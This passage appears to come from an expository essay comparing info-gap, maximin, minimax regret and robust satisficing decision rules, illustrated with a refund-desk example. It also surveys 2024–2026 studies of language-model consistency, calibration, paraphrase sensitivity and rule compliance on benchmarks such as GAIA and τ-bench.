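Ben-Haim answered Sniedovich in a 2012 article on risk analysis that doesn't mention the radius of stability. His main reply is that worst-case analysis shows how bad things could get, while info-gap shows how wrong the analyst's models can be with an acceptable outcome still guaranteed. This is worth knowing when nobody can put a limit on the error.

Sniedovich disputes that wording because, in his view, info-gap only shows how large the safe region around the estimate is. The firm's estimate can be wrong by 10 and Model P will still meet the requirement, yet an error of 0.55 makes it fail, so "How wrong can the estimate be?" has no single answer for Model P. Ben-Haim's version avoids this problem by including the word "guaranteed", since Model P is sure to succeed only for errors up to 0.5. Many users drop that word. Sniedovich (2008), in *Info-gap decision theory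 and the small applied world of environmental decision-making*, lists several ecology papers that frame the question only as how wrong one can be and still get an acceptable result.

Ben-Haim adds that info-gap doesn't require a known worst case, which helps when, for example, experts disagree about climate models and can't say how large the models' errors could be. Sniedovich objects that an unlimited range can still contain a worst case. For example, s² + sx − x² has a lowest value for each fixed x, even if s can be any number.

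That is true of some problems but not of the refund desk. If Model C's monthly result can fall by 40h and h has no limit, there is no worst month, so maximin applied to earnings can't rank the models, but info-gap can. Sniedovich's reformulation gives the same ranking because it is the same calculation, so he can fairly say that maximin works with unlimited ranges. Ben-Haim is still right that, in practice, a firm can do the calculation without knowing how bad things could get.

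On locality, Ben-Haim writes that small robustness justifies confidence only near the models, while large robustness justifies it "over a wide domain of deviation". Using the analyst's estimate therefore doesn't make the theory local. He leaves the analyst to judge whether a given robustness is large.

This reply partly answers the objection from the Portuguese example. A robustness of 1 on a scale of 10 is small, so Ben-Haim would presumably warn the firm not to trust Model E very far. But the firm still has to choose a model, and Model E still ranks higher.

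The reply also depends on knowledge from outside the theory, because the firm can't judge whether a robustness of 3.0 is large without some idea of how big errors tend to be. It might get that idea from experience. If conditions after its last takeover corresponded to an error of 2, for example, a robustness of 3.0 means that Model S would have met the requirement comfortably. With no such comparison, and no limit on the possible error, any finite robustness covers a vanishingly small part of the range.

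Burgman offered a different defence in 2008. An ecologist eventually has to settle on a plan, such as buying land or building a fence, and it is then natural to ask how far conditions can depart from its assumptions before the plan fails. This is a sensible use of a local measure. Sniedovich replies that he knows of no paper in conservation biology that used info-gap only to check a decision already made. The papers used it to find robust decisions under severe uncertainty, and Burgman had co-written one that recommended it as standard practice in planning nature reserves. Burgman's defence therefore supports a narrower use of the method than the one he had promoted.

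### Appeals to plausibility

Ben-Haim's theory doesn't include the assumption that small errors are more plausible than large ones, which would be the obvious way to justify a search around the estimate. Sniedovich (2011), in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory Review # 28*, quotes him as writing that we can speak of uncertainty without any concept of likelihood, plausibility or belief.

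Some users have added the assumption themselves. According to Sniedovich's *Debunking* page, two papers on flood risk gave the info-gap sets a likelihood structure, and a paper on invasive species required the starting estimate to be "reasonable".

Hayes, Barry and colleagues (2013), in *Severe uncertainty and info‐gap decision theory*, reviewed the method's use in ecology and raised four concerns, including such ad hoc appeals to plausibility. They wrote that plausibility is "incompatible with the theory's core premise", so conclusions that rest on it have no logical foundation. Their other concerns were sensitivity to the initial estimate, the local nature of the analysis, and arbitrary choices in the description of errors. They advised ecologists not to use info-gap as a default under severe uncertainty, and to explain in each application why they expect it to give useful answers.

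Incompatibility with the premise is a problem for the theory, but a deployer could drop the premise and keep the calculation. The firm would then have to say how much more plausible small errors are, because the ordering alone isn't enough. If it claims only that larger errors are no more likely than smaller ones, all errors from 0 to 10 could be equally likely, in which case Model P fails 1% of the time and Model E fails 90% of the time. All errors could also be spread evenly between 0 and 0.6, in which case Model P fails one time in six and Model E never fails. To choose between the models, the firm needs something like the 91% figure, which is a probability.

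The concern about arbitrary descriptions of error is more serious when conditions can change in more than one way. Sniedovich (2022), in *Review 3-2022*, gives the example of a climate problem involving degrees of temperature, parts per million and square kilometres, and asks how to measure distance across them. A refund desk has the same difficulty if one model meets the requirement as long as the Portuguese share is at most 10% and the fraud rate has risen by at most 5 percentage points, while a second model's limits are 20% and 2 points.

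| One unit of error means | Robustness of the first model | Robustness of the second model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points of Portuguese and 1 point of fraud | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 points of Portuguese and 5 points of fraud | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The firm's choice changes even though both models stay the same. The firm has to decide how large a rise in fraud is comparable to a given rise in Portuguese requests, and it is hard to see how the firm could do that without considering which changes are likely.

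Hayes and colleagues also found that ecologists applied info-gap almost entirely to uncertain parameters, the numbers in a model. They usually ignored uncertainty about the model's structure and about whether its parameters vary together, which can be just as severe. The refund firm could make the same mistake by varying Model C's loss per unit of change between 30 and 50 without questioning whether the relationship is linear.

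### Sprenger's assessment

The philosopher Jan Sprenger accepts much of the criticism but still sees a use for info-gap. *Environmental Risk Analysis* (Sprenger 2012) describes an attempt to save the Sumatran rhino. Scientists compared moving the animals, creating a new reserve and breeding them in captivity. They recommended captive breeding because it had the highest expected utility, but the results were disastrous. In a simplified version of the scientists' figures, captive breeding scored 0.9 against poaching but only 0.01 if the captive herd suffered a demographic accident, the most probable hazard.

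Regan and colleagues, including Ben-Haim, later applied info-gap to these probabilities and utilities. Captive breeding remained the best option only if the errors were small, and with larger errors a new reserve was better. Sprenger concludes that info-gap improved on a naive expected-utility calculation here. He also says that it measures only local robustness and would be clearly inadequate if the initial estimate were grossly mistaken.

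The rhino case is weak evidence that info-gap leads to better decisions, because the reanalysis came after everyone knew that captive breeding had failed. It does show that checking values near an estimate can expose a fragile recommendation. Here too, the method supplemented expected utility rather than replacing it, by testing how far the estimated probabilities and utilities could be wrong before the recommendation changed.

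An earlier draft by Sprenger questioned using info-gap for systems such as the climate, where small changes can have disproportionate effects and the conditions under which a policy works may form irregular regions. Model P's failures are irregular in this way. Sprenger nevertheless argued in 2010 that there is often no alternative to local methods, and placed Sniedovich in a "globalist camp" that opposed them. Sniedovich rejected the label in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory Review # 27* (2011). He wrote that some problems need local analysis and others need global analysis, and that he objects only to using a local method where a global one is needed. The two therefore disagree much less than the tone of their exchange suggests.

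### How the dispute continued

Sniedovich began a campaign against the use of info-gap in Australia at the end of 2006. In May 2013 he issued what he described as a third and final call to reassess info-gap, citing Hayes and colleagues as a sign of success. He revived the campaign at the end of 2021 because a chapter by Ben-Haim in a 2019 handbook on decisions under deep uncertainty again presented info-gap as a method for such problems and did not mention the radius of stability.

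The chapter says that worst-case analysis "bears some similarity" to info-gap. In one of his January 2022 reviews, Sniedovich responded with two further proofs that info-gap is a maximin model, and remarked that Ben-Haim was in effect calling the method similar to itself. Ben-Haim and colleagues had written in 2009 that either approach can represent the other mathematically, so Sniedovich also challenged info-gap scholars to express two standard maximin problems in info-gap form. His own theorem shows only that info-gap models are maximin models, not the converse.

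The other review concerns a 2018 paper in which McPhail and colleagues compare measures of robustness. They left out info-gap because it assesses robustness only locally and so doesn't suit deep uncertainty. Sniedovich welcomed the omission but complained that they had put info-gap and maximin in separate categories. So by 2018 some specialists had accepted the locality objection but seem not to have accepted, or perhaps noticed, the maximin theorem. The locality objection is arguably the more important of the two, since it affects when one should use info-gap, while the theorem affects how one should classify it.

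### When the estimate is a benchmark score

A deployer's estimate is often a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. Searching around that score can be informative if the questions resemble the deployer's own cases and the model gets steadily worse as conditions change. For example, the refund firm could add more and more spelling mistakes to its test requests and record the point at which each model first misses the requirement. That would be a proper use of the radius of stability, because the firm knows its starting point and what it is varying.

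The search can mislead badly if the firm takes its unit of error from the benchmark itself. Suppose Model C handles 90% of 1,000 test requests correctly and the firm needs 80%. The standard error, or typical sampling error in such a score, is about 0.95 percentage points, so Model C can fall more than ten standard errors below its score and still be good enough. That margin covers only the luck of which requests were in the sample, however large it looks. The standard error doesn't measure the risk that Model C's success rate will drop to 70% on new products if the firm takes over a competitor.

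Model C's estimated score may also be too high, especially if the firm chose Model C because it came top among many candidates. The firm can check whether this matters by repeating the calculation with different estimates. With a requirement of 50, lowering the estimate from 100 to 85 cuts Model C's robustness from 1.25 to 0.875, and the choice switches to Model S. The switch happens at 90, so a modest overestimate is enough to change the choice. With a requirement of 30, info-gap picks Model S unless the estimate for Model C is above 150. The choice at 30 is therefore much less sensitive to errors in Model C's score than the choice at 50.

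Moving the estimate won't show how the models behave under very different conditions, so the firm also needs some tests far from the benchmark. In the Portuguese example, it could test both models with Portuguese shares of 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. Model E would fail five of the six tests and Model P would pass them all. But those tests would miss Model P's failures between 5% and 6%, which a search outward from the estimate would find. The firm would most need to know about those failures if it were about to open a branch where one customer in eighteen (about 5.6%) writes in Portuguese.

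## Computer comparisons of the rules

The rules can disagree, as in the refund desk example, but a few invented tables can't show how often this happens. Several researchers have applied different rules to the same problem and compared the resulting choices. Their problems are more realistic, and most come from ecology, water supply and climate policy.

### Testing a herd for disease

In *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds*, Troffaes and Gosling (2012) asked how many animals customs officials should test in an imported herd of 250. An infected herd that gets through costs 10 million units. If any test is positive, officials destroy the herd at a cost of 100,000. Testing m animals costs 1,000(m − 1)², so ten tests cost 81,000. The main unknown is r, the probability that any one animal is infected.

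The expected-value calculation used four probability distributions for r, with averages from 0.0002 to 0.0016. The best number of tests rose from 2 to 10. The info-gap calculation allowed r to take any value between 0 and h and set a limit on the expected cost.

| Highest acceptable expected cost (millions) | Tests recommended by info-gap | Largest r at which the cost stays within the limit |
|---|---|---|
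| 0.5 | 2 | 0.000207 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.000426 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.000912 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.001479 |
| 4 | 13 | 0.002163 |

The two methods agree closely. With an average r of 0.0016, expected value also leads to ten tests, at an expected cost of almost exactly 3 million. Troffaes and Gosling don't find this very surprising, because they gave both methods similarly pessimistic inputs.

They also applied a weaker test called maximality. An option is maximal if no other option has a better expected result under every admissible set of probabilities. When r can be anything up to 0.001479, every number of tests from 1 to 10 is maximal. Maximality therefore rules out wasteful plans but leaves the officials to choose among the rest.

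Troffaes and Gosling then prove that part of this pattern holds in general. Info-gap picks the same option as Gilboa and Schmeidler's worst-case rule, applied to the same sets, if two conditions hold. The requirement must equal the best result that any option can guarantee at error h, and that guarantee must start to worsen as soon as h grows. Their proof leaves the problem unchanged, whereas Sniedovich's earlier proof required redefining the payoff.

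The theorem explains why the two rules disagreed about the refund desk. With errors of up to 2, maximin picked Model S, while info-gap with a requirement of 50 picked Model C. They disagreed because the firm required 50, but the best guarantee at an error of 2 is Model S's 40. If the firm lowers its requirement to 40, info-gap also picks Model S, which has a robustness of 2, compared with 1.5 for Model C. A requirement of 50 corresponds to an error of 1.25, and at that error maximin also picks Model C, which guarantees 50, compared with 47.5 for Model S.

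When the conditions fail, the rules can rank plans differently. Suppose one plan always costs slightly less than another, but the worst-case costs of both jump past the limit at the same error h. Info-gap rates the plans equal, even though one is cheaper. Now suppose neither plan costs anything at an error of 1, but beyond that one plan's cost starts to rise immediately, while the other stays free up to an error of 2. A worst-case rule applied at an error of 1 rates them equal, even though one can withstand more error. Troffaes and Gosling think any reasonable person would prefer the worst-case rule's ranking in the first example and info-gap's in the second.

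Another theorem is that, if the guarantee worsens steadily, every info-gap choice for errors up to h is maximal at h. However, a maximal option may not be an info-gap choice. At the refund desk, only Model C is maximal while h is below 0.8, because its worst result is then higher than Model S's best. Above 0.8 both models are maximal, but Model S isn't an info-gap choice until h passes 1.33. In the herd problem, the info-gap choices included every maximal option. A deployer could use info-gap to draw up a shortlist, but it might leave out a maximal model.

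The agreement with expected value is less well established than the theorems. The herd problem has one main unknown and treats infections as independent. It also fixes the cost of an outbreak, although government experts had put the cost of an unknown disease at anywhere from £0.5 billion to £6 billion.

### How long to search for a weed

A problem with a similar structure can also split the rules. McCarthy (2014), in *Contending with uncertainty in conservation management decisions*, considers a manager who must decide how long to search a site for an invasive plant. All costs are in hours of work. Removing the plant takes 3 hours if the manager finds it and 10 if it escapes notice. McCarthy assumes in some of the examples that the plant is present with probability 0.4 and that the detection rate is 2 per hour. With those figures, the formulas in the paper give these search times:

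| Aim | Hours of searching |
|---|---|
| Minimax regret | 0.67 |
| Lowest expected cost | 0.86 |
| Best chance of keeping the total to 4 hours | 1 |
| Maximin | 1.32 |
| Best chance of keeping the total to 6 hours | 3 |

The longest search is more than four times as long as the shortest. Minimax regret leads to less searching than expected value does, because hours wasted on a clean site count as regret the same way as losses from a missed plant. It gives the same answer as expected value would if the plant had a probability of about 0.27 of being present.

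Unusually, the rows with a fixed limit don't depend on the probability of presence or the detection rate. The manager subtracts the 3 hours needed for removal from the limit and spends the rest searching. This avoids two difficult estimates, but the answer depends entirely on the limit, and McCarthy doubts that many managers are equally content with any total below the limit and indifferent to how far they exceed it.

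Info-gap's recommendation for this problem depended on the starting estimates and on whether their errors were modeled as additive or multiplicative. McCarthy, who has published several info-gap papers, now thinks choosing how to model the errors is about as hard as choosing a probability distribution.

### Climate policy and water supply

Larger studies have compared whole planning methods. *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty* (Hall, Lempert and colleagues, 2012) applied info-gap and Robust Decision Making to paths for greenhouse gas emissions. Lempert had helped develop Robust Decision Making, and Hall had published work with info-gap. The team ran four strategies through 2,662 possible futures in a model of the climate and the economy. In some futures, an Atlantic ocean current collapses once carbon dioxide passes an unknown threshold.

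Hall and colleagues report that the two methods gave "similar but not identical policy recommendations". The methods differ in the order of their steps, how they treat gains and losses, and how they use imprecise probabilities. Hall and colleagues add that neither method strictly ranks the options, since both only summarise the trade-offs for the decision-maker.

Sniedovich (2011), in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory Review # 29*, objects that info-gap authors, including Ben-Haim, do tell users to pick the most robust option. He also complains that the preprint doesn't specify the function that scores each strategy, so readers can't check the results. His best point is that four strategies in 2,662 futures give only 10,648 results, few enough for a computer to check every one, so the team didn't need a method that searches outward from an estimate. A deployer with two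 models and a few thousand recorded requests could also check every result and wouldn't need such a method.

*Selecting Portfolios of Water Supply and Demand Management Strategies Under Uncertainty* (Matrosov, Padula and Harou, 2013) makes a similar comparison for the Thames water system in England, with economic optimisation instead of info-gap.

Studies like these usually cover a few methods and one problem. In *Robustness Metrics*, McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018) compared ten measures on three problems and asked why the measures disagree. They broke each measure into three steps. The first converts the results, for instance into regrets or passes and fails, or leaves them unchanged. The second selects which futures count, such as the worst one or all of them. The third combines the remaining figures, perhaps as an average or a measure of spread.

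Their problems were water supply in Adelaide (72 plans and 125 futures), the operation of Lake Como in Italy (19 policies and 28 futures), and flood protection on an invented Dutch river called the Waas (11 plans and 3,000 futures). For each pair of measures, they counted how often both ranked two plans in the same order. In the table below, "equal weights" means the average over all futures, and "drop below median" adds up how far a plan's worse results fall below its median.

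| Agreement between | Adelaide supply | Como flooding | Como irrigation | Waas damage | Waas casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights and minimax regret | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% |
| Maximin and equal weights | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Maximin and minimax regret | 46% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 89% |
| Minimax regret and drop below median | 63% | 97% | 6% | 87% | 89% |

Equal weights and minimax regret agree well throughout, although the first uses an average and the second a worst case. Maximin agrees with both except in Adelaide, where many plans meet demand in no year of the worst future. Maximin ranks these plans equally, as with the law against automated refunds.

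The last row matters most for anyone tempted to choose a model for its steadiness. Drop below median measures how steady a plan is compared with its own usual result, even if that result is poor. At Lake Como, it ranks the policies for irrigation in nearly the reverse order to minimax regret, but the two measures agree almost completely for flooding, with the same policies and futures. McPhail and colleagues attribute this difference to shrinking snowmelt, which reduces the summer water supply unevenly across the futures.

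A measure of spread can even favour an option that is worse in every state. If the refund firm considered only states 1 and 2, Model C would earn 100 and 60, and Model S would earn 60 and 55. Model S's earnings vary far less, but Model C earns more in both states. McPhail and colleagues warn that measures using variance treat good and bad surprises alike. Kwakkel, Eker and Pruyt (2016), in *How robust is a robust policy?*, compared five measures on European energy policy and recommend using several. They found it particularly useful to report the average and the spread separately, which would let the refund firm see how much it would give up in average earnings for steadier results.

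A deployer mostly cares about the top of the list, but the agreement percentages cover all pairs of plans, so two measures can agree closely and still lead to different choices. Eleven plans form 55 pairs, so 98% agreement means that the measures order one pair differently. If that pair is the top two, they rank different plans first. The plans had also come through an earlier round of optimisation, so the figures may not apply to an unfiltered list of models.

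### Robust satisficing in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers have developed their own rules for distribution shift. In distributionally robust optimisation, the user starts from a reference distribution P₀, usually the data, and fixes a radius r. The method considers every distribution within distance r of P₀ and picks the option with the best worst-case average:

max over m of (min over P with distance(P, P₀) ≤ r of the average result of m under P)

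This is Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule with one particular set of probabilities. The user has to decide in advance how large a shift, r, to prepare for. If r is too small, the real shift may fall outside the set, and if r is too large, the choice may be needlessly cautious.

In 2023 Long, Sim and Zhou published a model that replaces the radius with a target, τ. They called it robust satisficing, the name that Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso had used for a different rule. It picks the option with the lowest fragility, defined as

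fragility(m) = the smallest k ≥ 0 for which the average result of m under P is at least τ − k × distance(P, P₀), for every P

An option may miss the target when conditions change, but its shortfall can't exceed k times the size of the change. An option that misses the target under P₀ itself doesn't qualify.

Suppose the refund firm expects test conditions, so P₀ gives state 1 a probability of 1. The distance from P₀ is the share of probability that moves to other states. If a share d moves to state 3, the worst state for both models, Model C averages 100 − 80d in case A and 100 − 180d in case B. Model S averages 60 − 30d in both cases. With a target of 50, the rules lead to the following choices.

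| Rule | Case A (failure is cheap) | Case B (failure is costly) |
|---|---|---|
| Distributionally robust optimisation | Model C if r is below 0.8 | Model C if r is below 0.27 |
| Info-gap (largest d at which the average is still 50) | Model C, 0.63 to 0.33 | Model S, 0.33 to 0.28 |
| Long, Sim and Zhou (lowest fragility) | Model S, 20 to 30 | Model S, 20 to 130 |

In case A, the two rules called robust satisficing select different models. Info-gap measures only how large a shift a model can take before it fails, so it selects Model C. Long, Sim and Zhou's rule also counts results after failure, where Model C ends up at 20 and Model S at 30, so it selects Model S. It therefore avoids the objection that info-gap covers only shifts near the estimate, but in this example it is as cautious as maximin applied to the models that meet the target.

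A high target can remove that caution altogether. Long, Sim and Zhou suggest setting the target a chosen percentage worse than the best result on the data. Model C earns 100 in test conditions, so any percentage below 40% puts the target above 60, which Model S can't reach. The firm would then choose Model C even in case B, no matter how much Model C lost in state 3.

*Robust Bayesian Satisficing* (Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin, 2023) extended the rule to a learner that makes a series of choices without knowing the payoffs in advance. In its main example, a patient with type 1 diabetes estimates the carbohydrate in a meal, often wrongly, and then chooses an insulin dose. Distributionally robust optimisation requires a range of plausible distributions for the errors in these estimates, which is hard to specify, but setting a target requires only a safe range of blood sugar, which doctors already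 use.

Saday and colleagues prove two bounds. The first limits the gap between the algorithm's performance and the best the rule could achieve if the payoffs were known. Under their assumptions about the payoffs, this gap grows more slowly than the number of rounds, regardless of the shifts. The second limits the total shortfall from the target and includes the sum of all the shifts so far. If conditions differ from the reference by the same amount every month, this bound therefore allows the shortfall to continue indefinitely. No algorithm can rule this out, since a large enough shift can make the target unattainable. In their experiments, which include the insulin problem, they report that the algorithm handles unknown shifts well compared with other robust methods.

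Li, Xu and Zhan (2024), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing*, studied what the rule guarantees when the reference distribution is only a sample. They measure results as losses and set the target τ at (1 + ε) times the lowest average loss on the sample. With enough data and no shift in conditions, the chosen option's true average loss lies between τ/(1 + ε) and τ. A tolerance of 10% therefore raises the average loss by at most about 10%. If conditions shift, the bounds widen by a multiple of the distance between the old distribution and the new one.

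In Li and colleagues' experiments, the rule did better than minimising the average loss on the sample, and its advantage grew with smaller samples and larger shifts. It was also less sensitive to its setting than distributionally robust optimisation was. However, the proofs assume that the loss changes at no more than a fixed rate L as a case changes, and the guarantee weakens as L grows. A brittle language model may handle "cancel my subscription" correctly and "end my plan" wrongly, so L could be very large for the models that worry a deployer. The guarantee also needs more data as the cases become more complex, which Li and colleagues list as an open problem. Customer messages are far more complex than a few measured quantities.

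### Choosing among published models

One comparison uses AI models as the options, though it concerns resource use, not stability. *A Differential Theory of Quality–Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (Ignatov, 2026) applies eight rules that need no fitting or extra settings to 96 published trade-offs between model quality and a single resource, such as computing power or response time. The rules picked a median of five different models per trade-off. The most and least demanding picks differed by a median factor of 19 in resource use and about 3.3 in error, adjusted for guessing.

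Some of this disagreement comes from defects in the rules. One rule in current use changed its pick on 94 of the 96 trade-offs when Ignatov changed the units, for instance from seconds to milliseconds. Info-gap had a similar problem when the refund firm had to put Portuguese requests and fraud on one scale. But much of the disagreement probably reflects real differences in how much accuracy the rules sacrifice to save resources. These figures aren't evidence about stability, because a model that uses few resources may be steady or erratic.

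Ignatov also derives a new rule and scores the others against it, and acknowledges that the new rule's own score is nearly true by definition. Any attempt to find the best rule by computer has a similar problem, because the choice of score determines the winner. Suppose a program simulates thousands of months of case B with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Model C earns more on average, about 74 a month compared with 56 for Model S. But Model S has the better worst month, 30 compared with −80, and it brings in at least 25 every month, while Model C does so in about 90% of months.

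The programmer also chooses the futures in a simulation. McCarthy wrote in 2014 that nobody had yet examined whether the models behind such methods were accurate enough to improve real conservation decisions. Records of past decisions could help to check this, but a firm couldn't use them to determine how much a bad month should count.

Running several rules is still useful because it shows a firm what its choice depends on. In case B, only expected value can favour Model C, and only if state 3 is unlikely enough, so the firm should focus on estimating that probability. In case A, the rules differ mainly in how much weight they give a bad month, and more simulations won't settle which weight is right.

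## Measurements of whether stronger models are less predictable

The refund table assumes that the model with the better average is also the one whose results drop sharply when conditions change. If the stronger model were also ahead in state 3, the firm wouldn't need a decision rule. Researchers have measured whether stronger models are less predictable, and the answer depends on which kind of predictability they measured.

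*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou et al., *Nature*, 2024) found that early models often avoided questions they couldn't answer, while larger models with more training on human feedback tended to give plausible wrong answers instead. The larger models still made mistakes on questions that people find easy, but their answers varied less when someone reworded a question. So even this evidence that stronger models are less predictable is mixed, and it comes from models that are now several generations old.

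### Fifteen models on two sets of tasks

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from early 2024 releases such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to 2026 releases such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model worked as an agent on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where the agent handles booking changes, cancellations and refunds, so it is much closer to the refund desk. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

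Every agent attempted every task five times. Where possible, the researchers switched off the deliberate randomness in the model's choice of words, so that any remaining variation came from the computing system. They then varied the conditions by writing five paraphrases of each instruction, making tools fail with a probability of 20%, and altering the format of the data and the tools. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was, and they had another model, GPT-4o, check the transcripts for broken rules.

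### The consistency score

Let p be the share of an agent's runs at one task that succeed. The consistency score is

consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task contributes 1 to the score if the agent always solves it or always fails it, and 0 if the agent solves it half the time. Suppose two agents each succeed in 60% of their runs. The first always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest, so it scores 1. The second has a 60% chance of solving each task, so it scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04. As in the gift-card example, the first agent is much easier to deploy.

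Five runs per task are too few to measure this precisely. By luck, the second agent will solve some tasks five times out of five and others only once or twice, which looks like consistency. Its measured score would average about 0.23 instead of 0.04.

This consistency measure partly depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of it. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task scores 0.64, and so does an agent with a 10% chance. A model can therefore score as more consistent because it nearly always succeeds or because it nearly always fails.

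### Small gains overall

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, while the overall reliability score rose only a little. The reliability gain was moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that agents can behave consistently more easily on structured tasks, whereas on the open web they can go wrong in many more ways.

The way the overall score is built explains part of this result. It averages consistency, resistance to changed conditions, and the quality of the agent's stated confidence. Leaving out rule-breaking is sensible, since an average could hide a rare disaster, but it also removes an area in which newer models clearly improved. Two of the three measures of resistance to changed conditions, for broken tools and altered formats, were already close to their maximum for most models, so they had little room to rise.

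The clearest sign of a conflict between capability and predictability is that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. For all models, agents' success varied considerably between runs. Rabanser and colleagues think larger models may know more ways to solve a task, so their runs diverge more. Some of the smaller models' consistency may instead come from failing the same tasks every time. The researchers give the same explanation for why some models were more consistent on harder tasks in GAIA. On the researchers' overall score, larger models still did better than smaller ones on average.

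The combined consistency figure also covers the agent's steps and its use of computing power. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and on GAIA the computing power used for a task varied a lot between runs. The order of the steps would matter to an auditor who has to reconstruct each decision, but not to a customer waiting for a refund.

### Confidence and broken rules

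An agent's confidence can be wrong in two ways, and they matter differently to a deployer. To measure calibration, Rabanser and colleagues sort an agent's answers into groups by stated confidence and compare the average confidence in each group with its success rate:

calibration = 1 − (weighted average of the gaps between confidence and success rate)

Each group's weight is its share of the answers. If an agent claims 90% confidence in a group of answers but gets only 55% of them right, that group has a gap of 0.35.

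Discrimination measures how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. It is the fraction of all success-failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a clerk decide which answers to check.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but stagnated or got worse on GAIA. Even on τ-bench, setting aside the least confident answers worked about as well for most models as setting aside answers at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

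In the earlier expected-value example, Model S failed more often than Model C but recognised the requests it couldn't handle. On the benchmark most like a refund desk, only recent, strong models had any useful ability to do this, so a firm shouldn't assume that a weaker model will be better at it.

Small models can be very overconfident. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, asked five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) how sure they were of their answers to MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. Their average confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. On easier tests the overconfidence largely disappeared. With one wording of the prompt, fewer than 1% of the replies from one of the models, Mistral-7B, contained a readable confidence figure on two of the tests.

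In the Princeton results, stronger models were also more predictable, most clearly in how well they followed rules. On τ-bench, the most capable model from each company complied best with rules such as checking a customer's identity and refusing unauthorised changes. Most of the remaining violations were mild, but the most common violation for all models was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is the most important mistake to avoid when handling refunds. These counts depend on GPT-4o's judgement of the transcripts, which the researchers list as a weakness.

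### Whether enough capability makes reliability redundant

Rabanser and colleagues discuss the objection that their whole approach is unnecessary because developers could make models reliable simply by making them more accurate. A model that is always right is also perfectly consistent, and it can truthfully claim complete confidence.

They accept this for a perfect model but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep writing harder tests. Until models are perfect, two with the same accuracy can differ greatly, as the two agents with 60% success do.

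The consistency formula shows how quickly that difference shrinks. If an agent's average success rate is a, its true consistency is at least (2a − 1)², the value when every task has the same chance of success.

| Average success rate | Lowest possible consistency | Chance of four successes in a row, if failures are random |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.04 | 13% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 66% |
| 98% | 0.92 | 92% |

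You can infer almost nothing about a model's consistency from 60% accuracy, but 98% accuracy largely determines it. The reply about harder tests matters less to deployers than to researchers, because a new benchmark doesn't make a firm's refund requests harder. If models keep improving, a firm with a fixed and fairly simple task will eventually have a model that is 98% accurate on it, and may already have one.

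The objection holds only under the conditions of the accuracy test. An agent could solve every test request and still fail when customers phrase things differently or the company changes its refund terms. High accuracy also doesn't limit the damage from failures on the remaining 2% of requests.

### Different wordings

Rewording a request is the mildest change in conditions, and several teams studied it in 2026. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (*Same Question, Different Answers*, 2026) gave 13 models factual and mathematical questions in several equivalent wordings. They used a model and a second program to discard paraphrases that changed the meaning. Human checkers agreed with the result for 92% to 98% of the pairs they examined, so a little of the apparent instability may come from faulty paraphrases.

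Average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 percentage points, even though many individual answers changed. For example, GPT-3.5's accuracy on one set of factual questions was 9.1% with the original wording and 6.8% when each question received its most common grade across all wordings. But the two grades differed on 21.8% of the questions. Some of those differences must be between a wrong answer and no answer, because too few answers were correct to account for all of them. That distinction matters for an agent handling refunds, because declining a case does less harm than deciding it wrongly.

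Stronger models tend to lose less accuracy when a question is reworded, although the advantage can be small. Rabanser and colleagues divide accuracy on paraphrases by accuracy on the original wording, and find that this ratio has improved modestly in the latest frontier models. A similar calculation from Faghih and colleagues' accuracy figures for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, shows the same pattern. Averaging over all wordings lowers accuracy by about 7% for the smallest Qwen 3 model, 6% for the largest and 5% for GPT-4.1.

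The advantage can also be very large. *Measured or Real?* (2026) reports how models do on 2,365 easy science questions under 32 versions of the prompt that differ in wording, option order and number of worked examples. Four of the models come from two generations of Alibaba's Qwen family.

| Model | Accuracy | Gap between best and worst version of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 61.0% | 26 points |
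| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 88.6% | 4 points |
| Qwen2, 0.5 billion parameters | 61.3% | 8 points |
| Qwen2, 1.5 billion parameters | 84.5% | 2 points |

In both generations, the larger model is more accurate and much steadier. But one of the two smallest models varies three times as much as the other, even though they are the same size and almost equally accurate. The number of worked examples accounts for most of the variation in the less steady model, and the wording accounts for most of it in the steadier one. A firm that compared only their average scores would have no reason to prefer either.

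Other small models show no such pattern. Karmakar and Chatterjee measured the gap between best and worst accuracy over four versions of a prompt for each of ten models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They found no reliable relation between that gap and model size on any of five tests. In the Llama and Gemma families, the larger of the two models was never steadier than the smaller. When the models judged whether film reviews were positive, the accuracy of Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, varied by 8 points, while that of Mistral-7B, with almost twice as many parameters, varied by 50.

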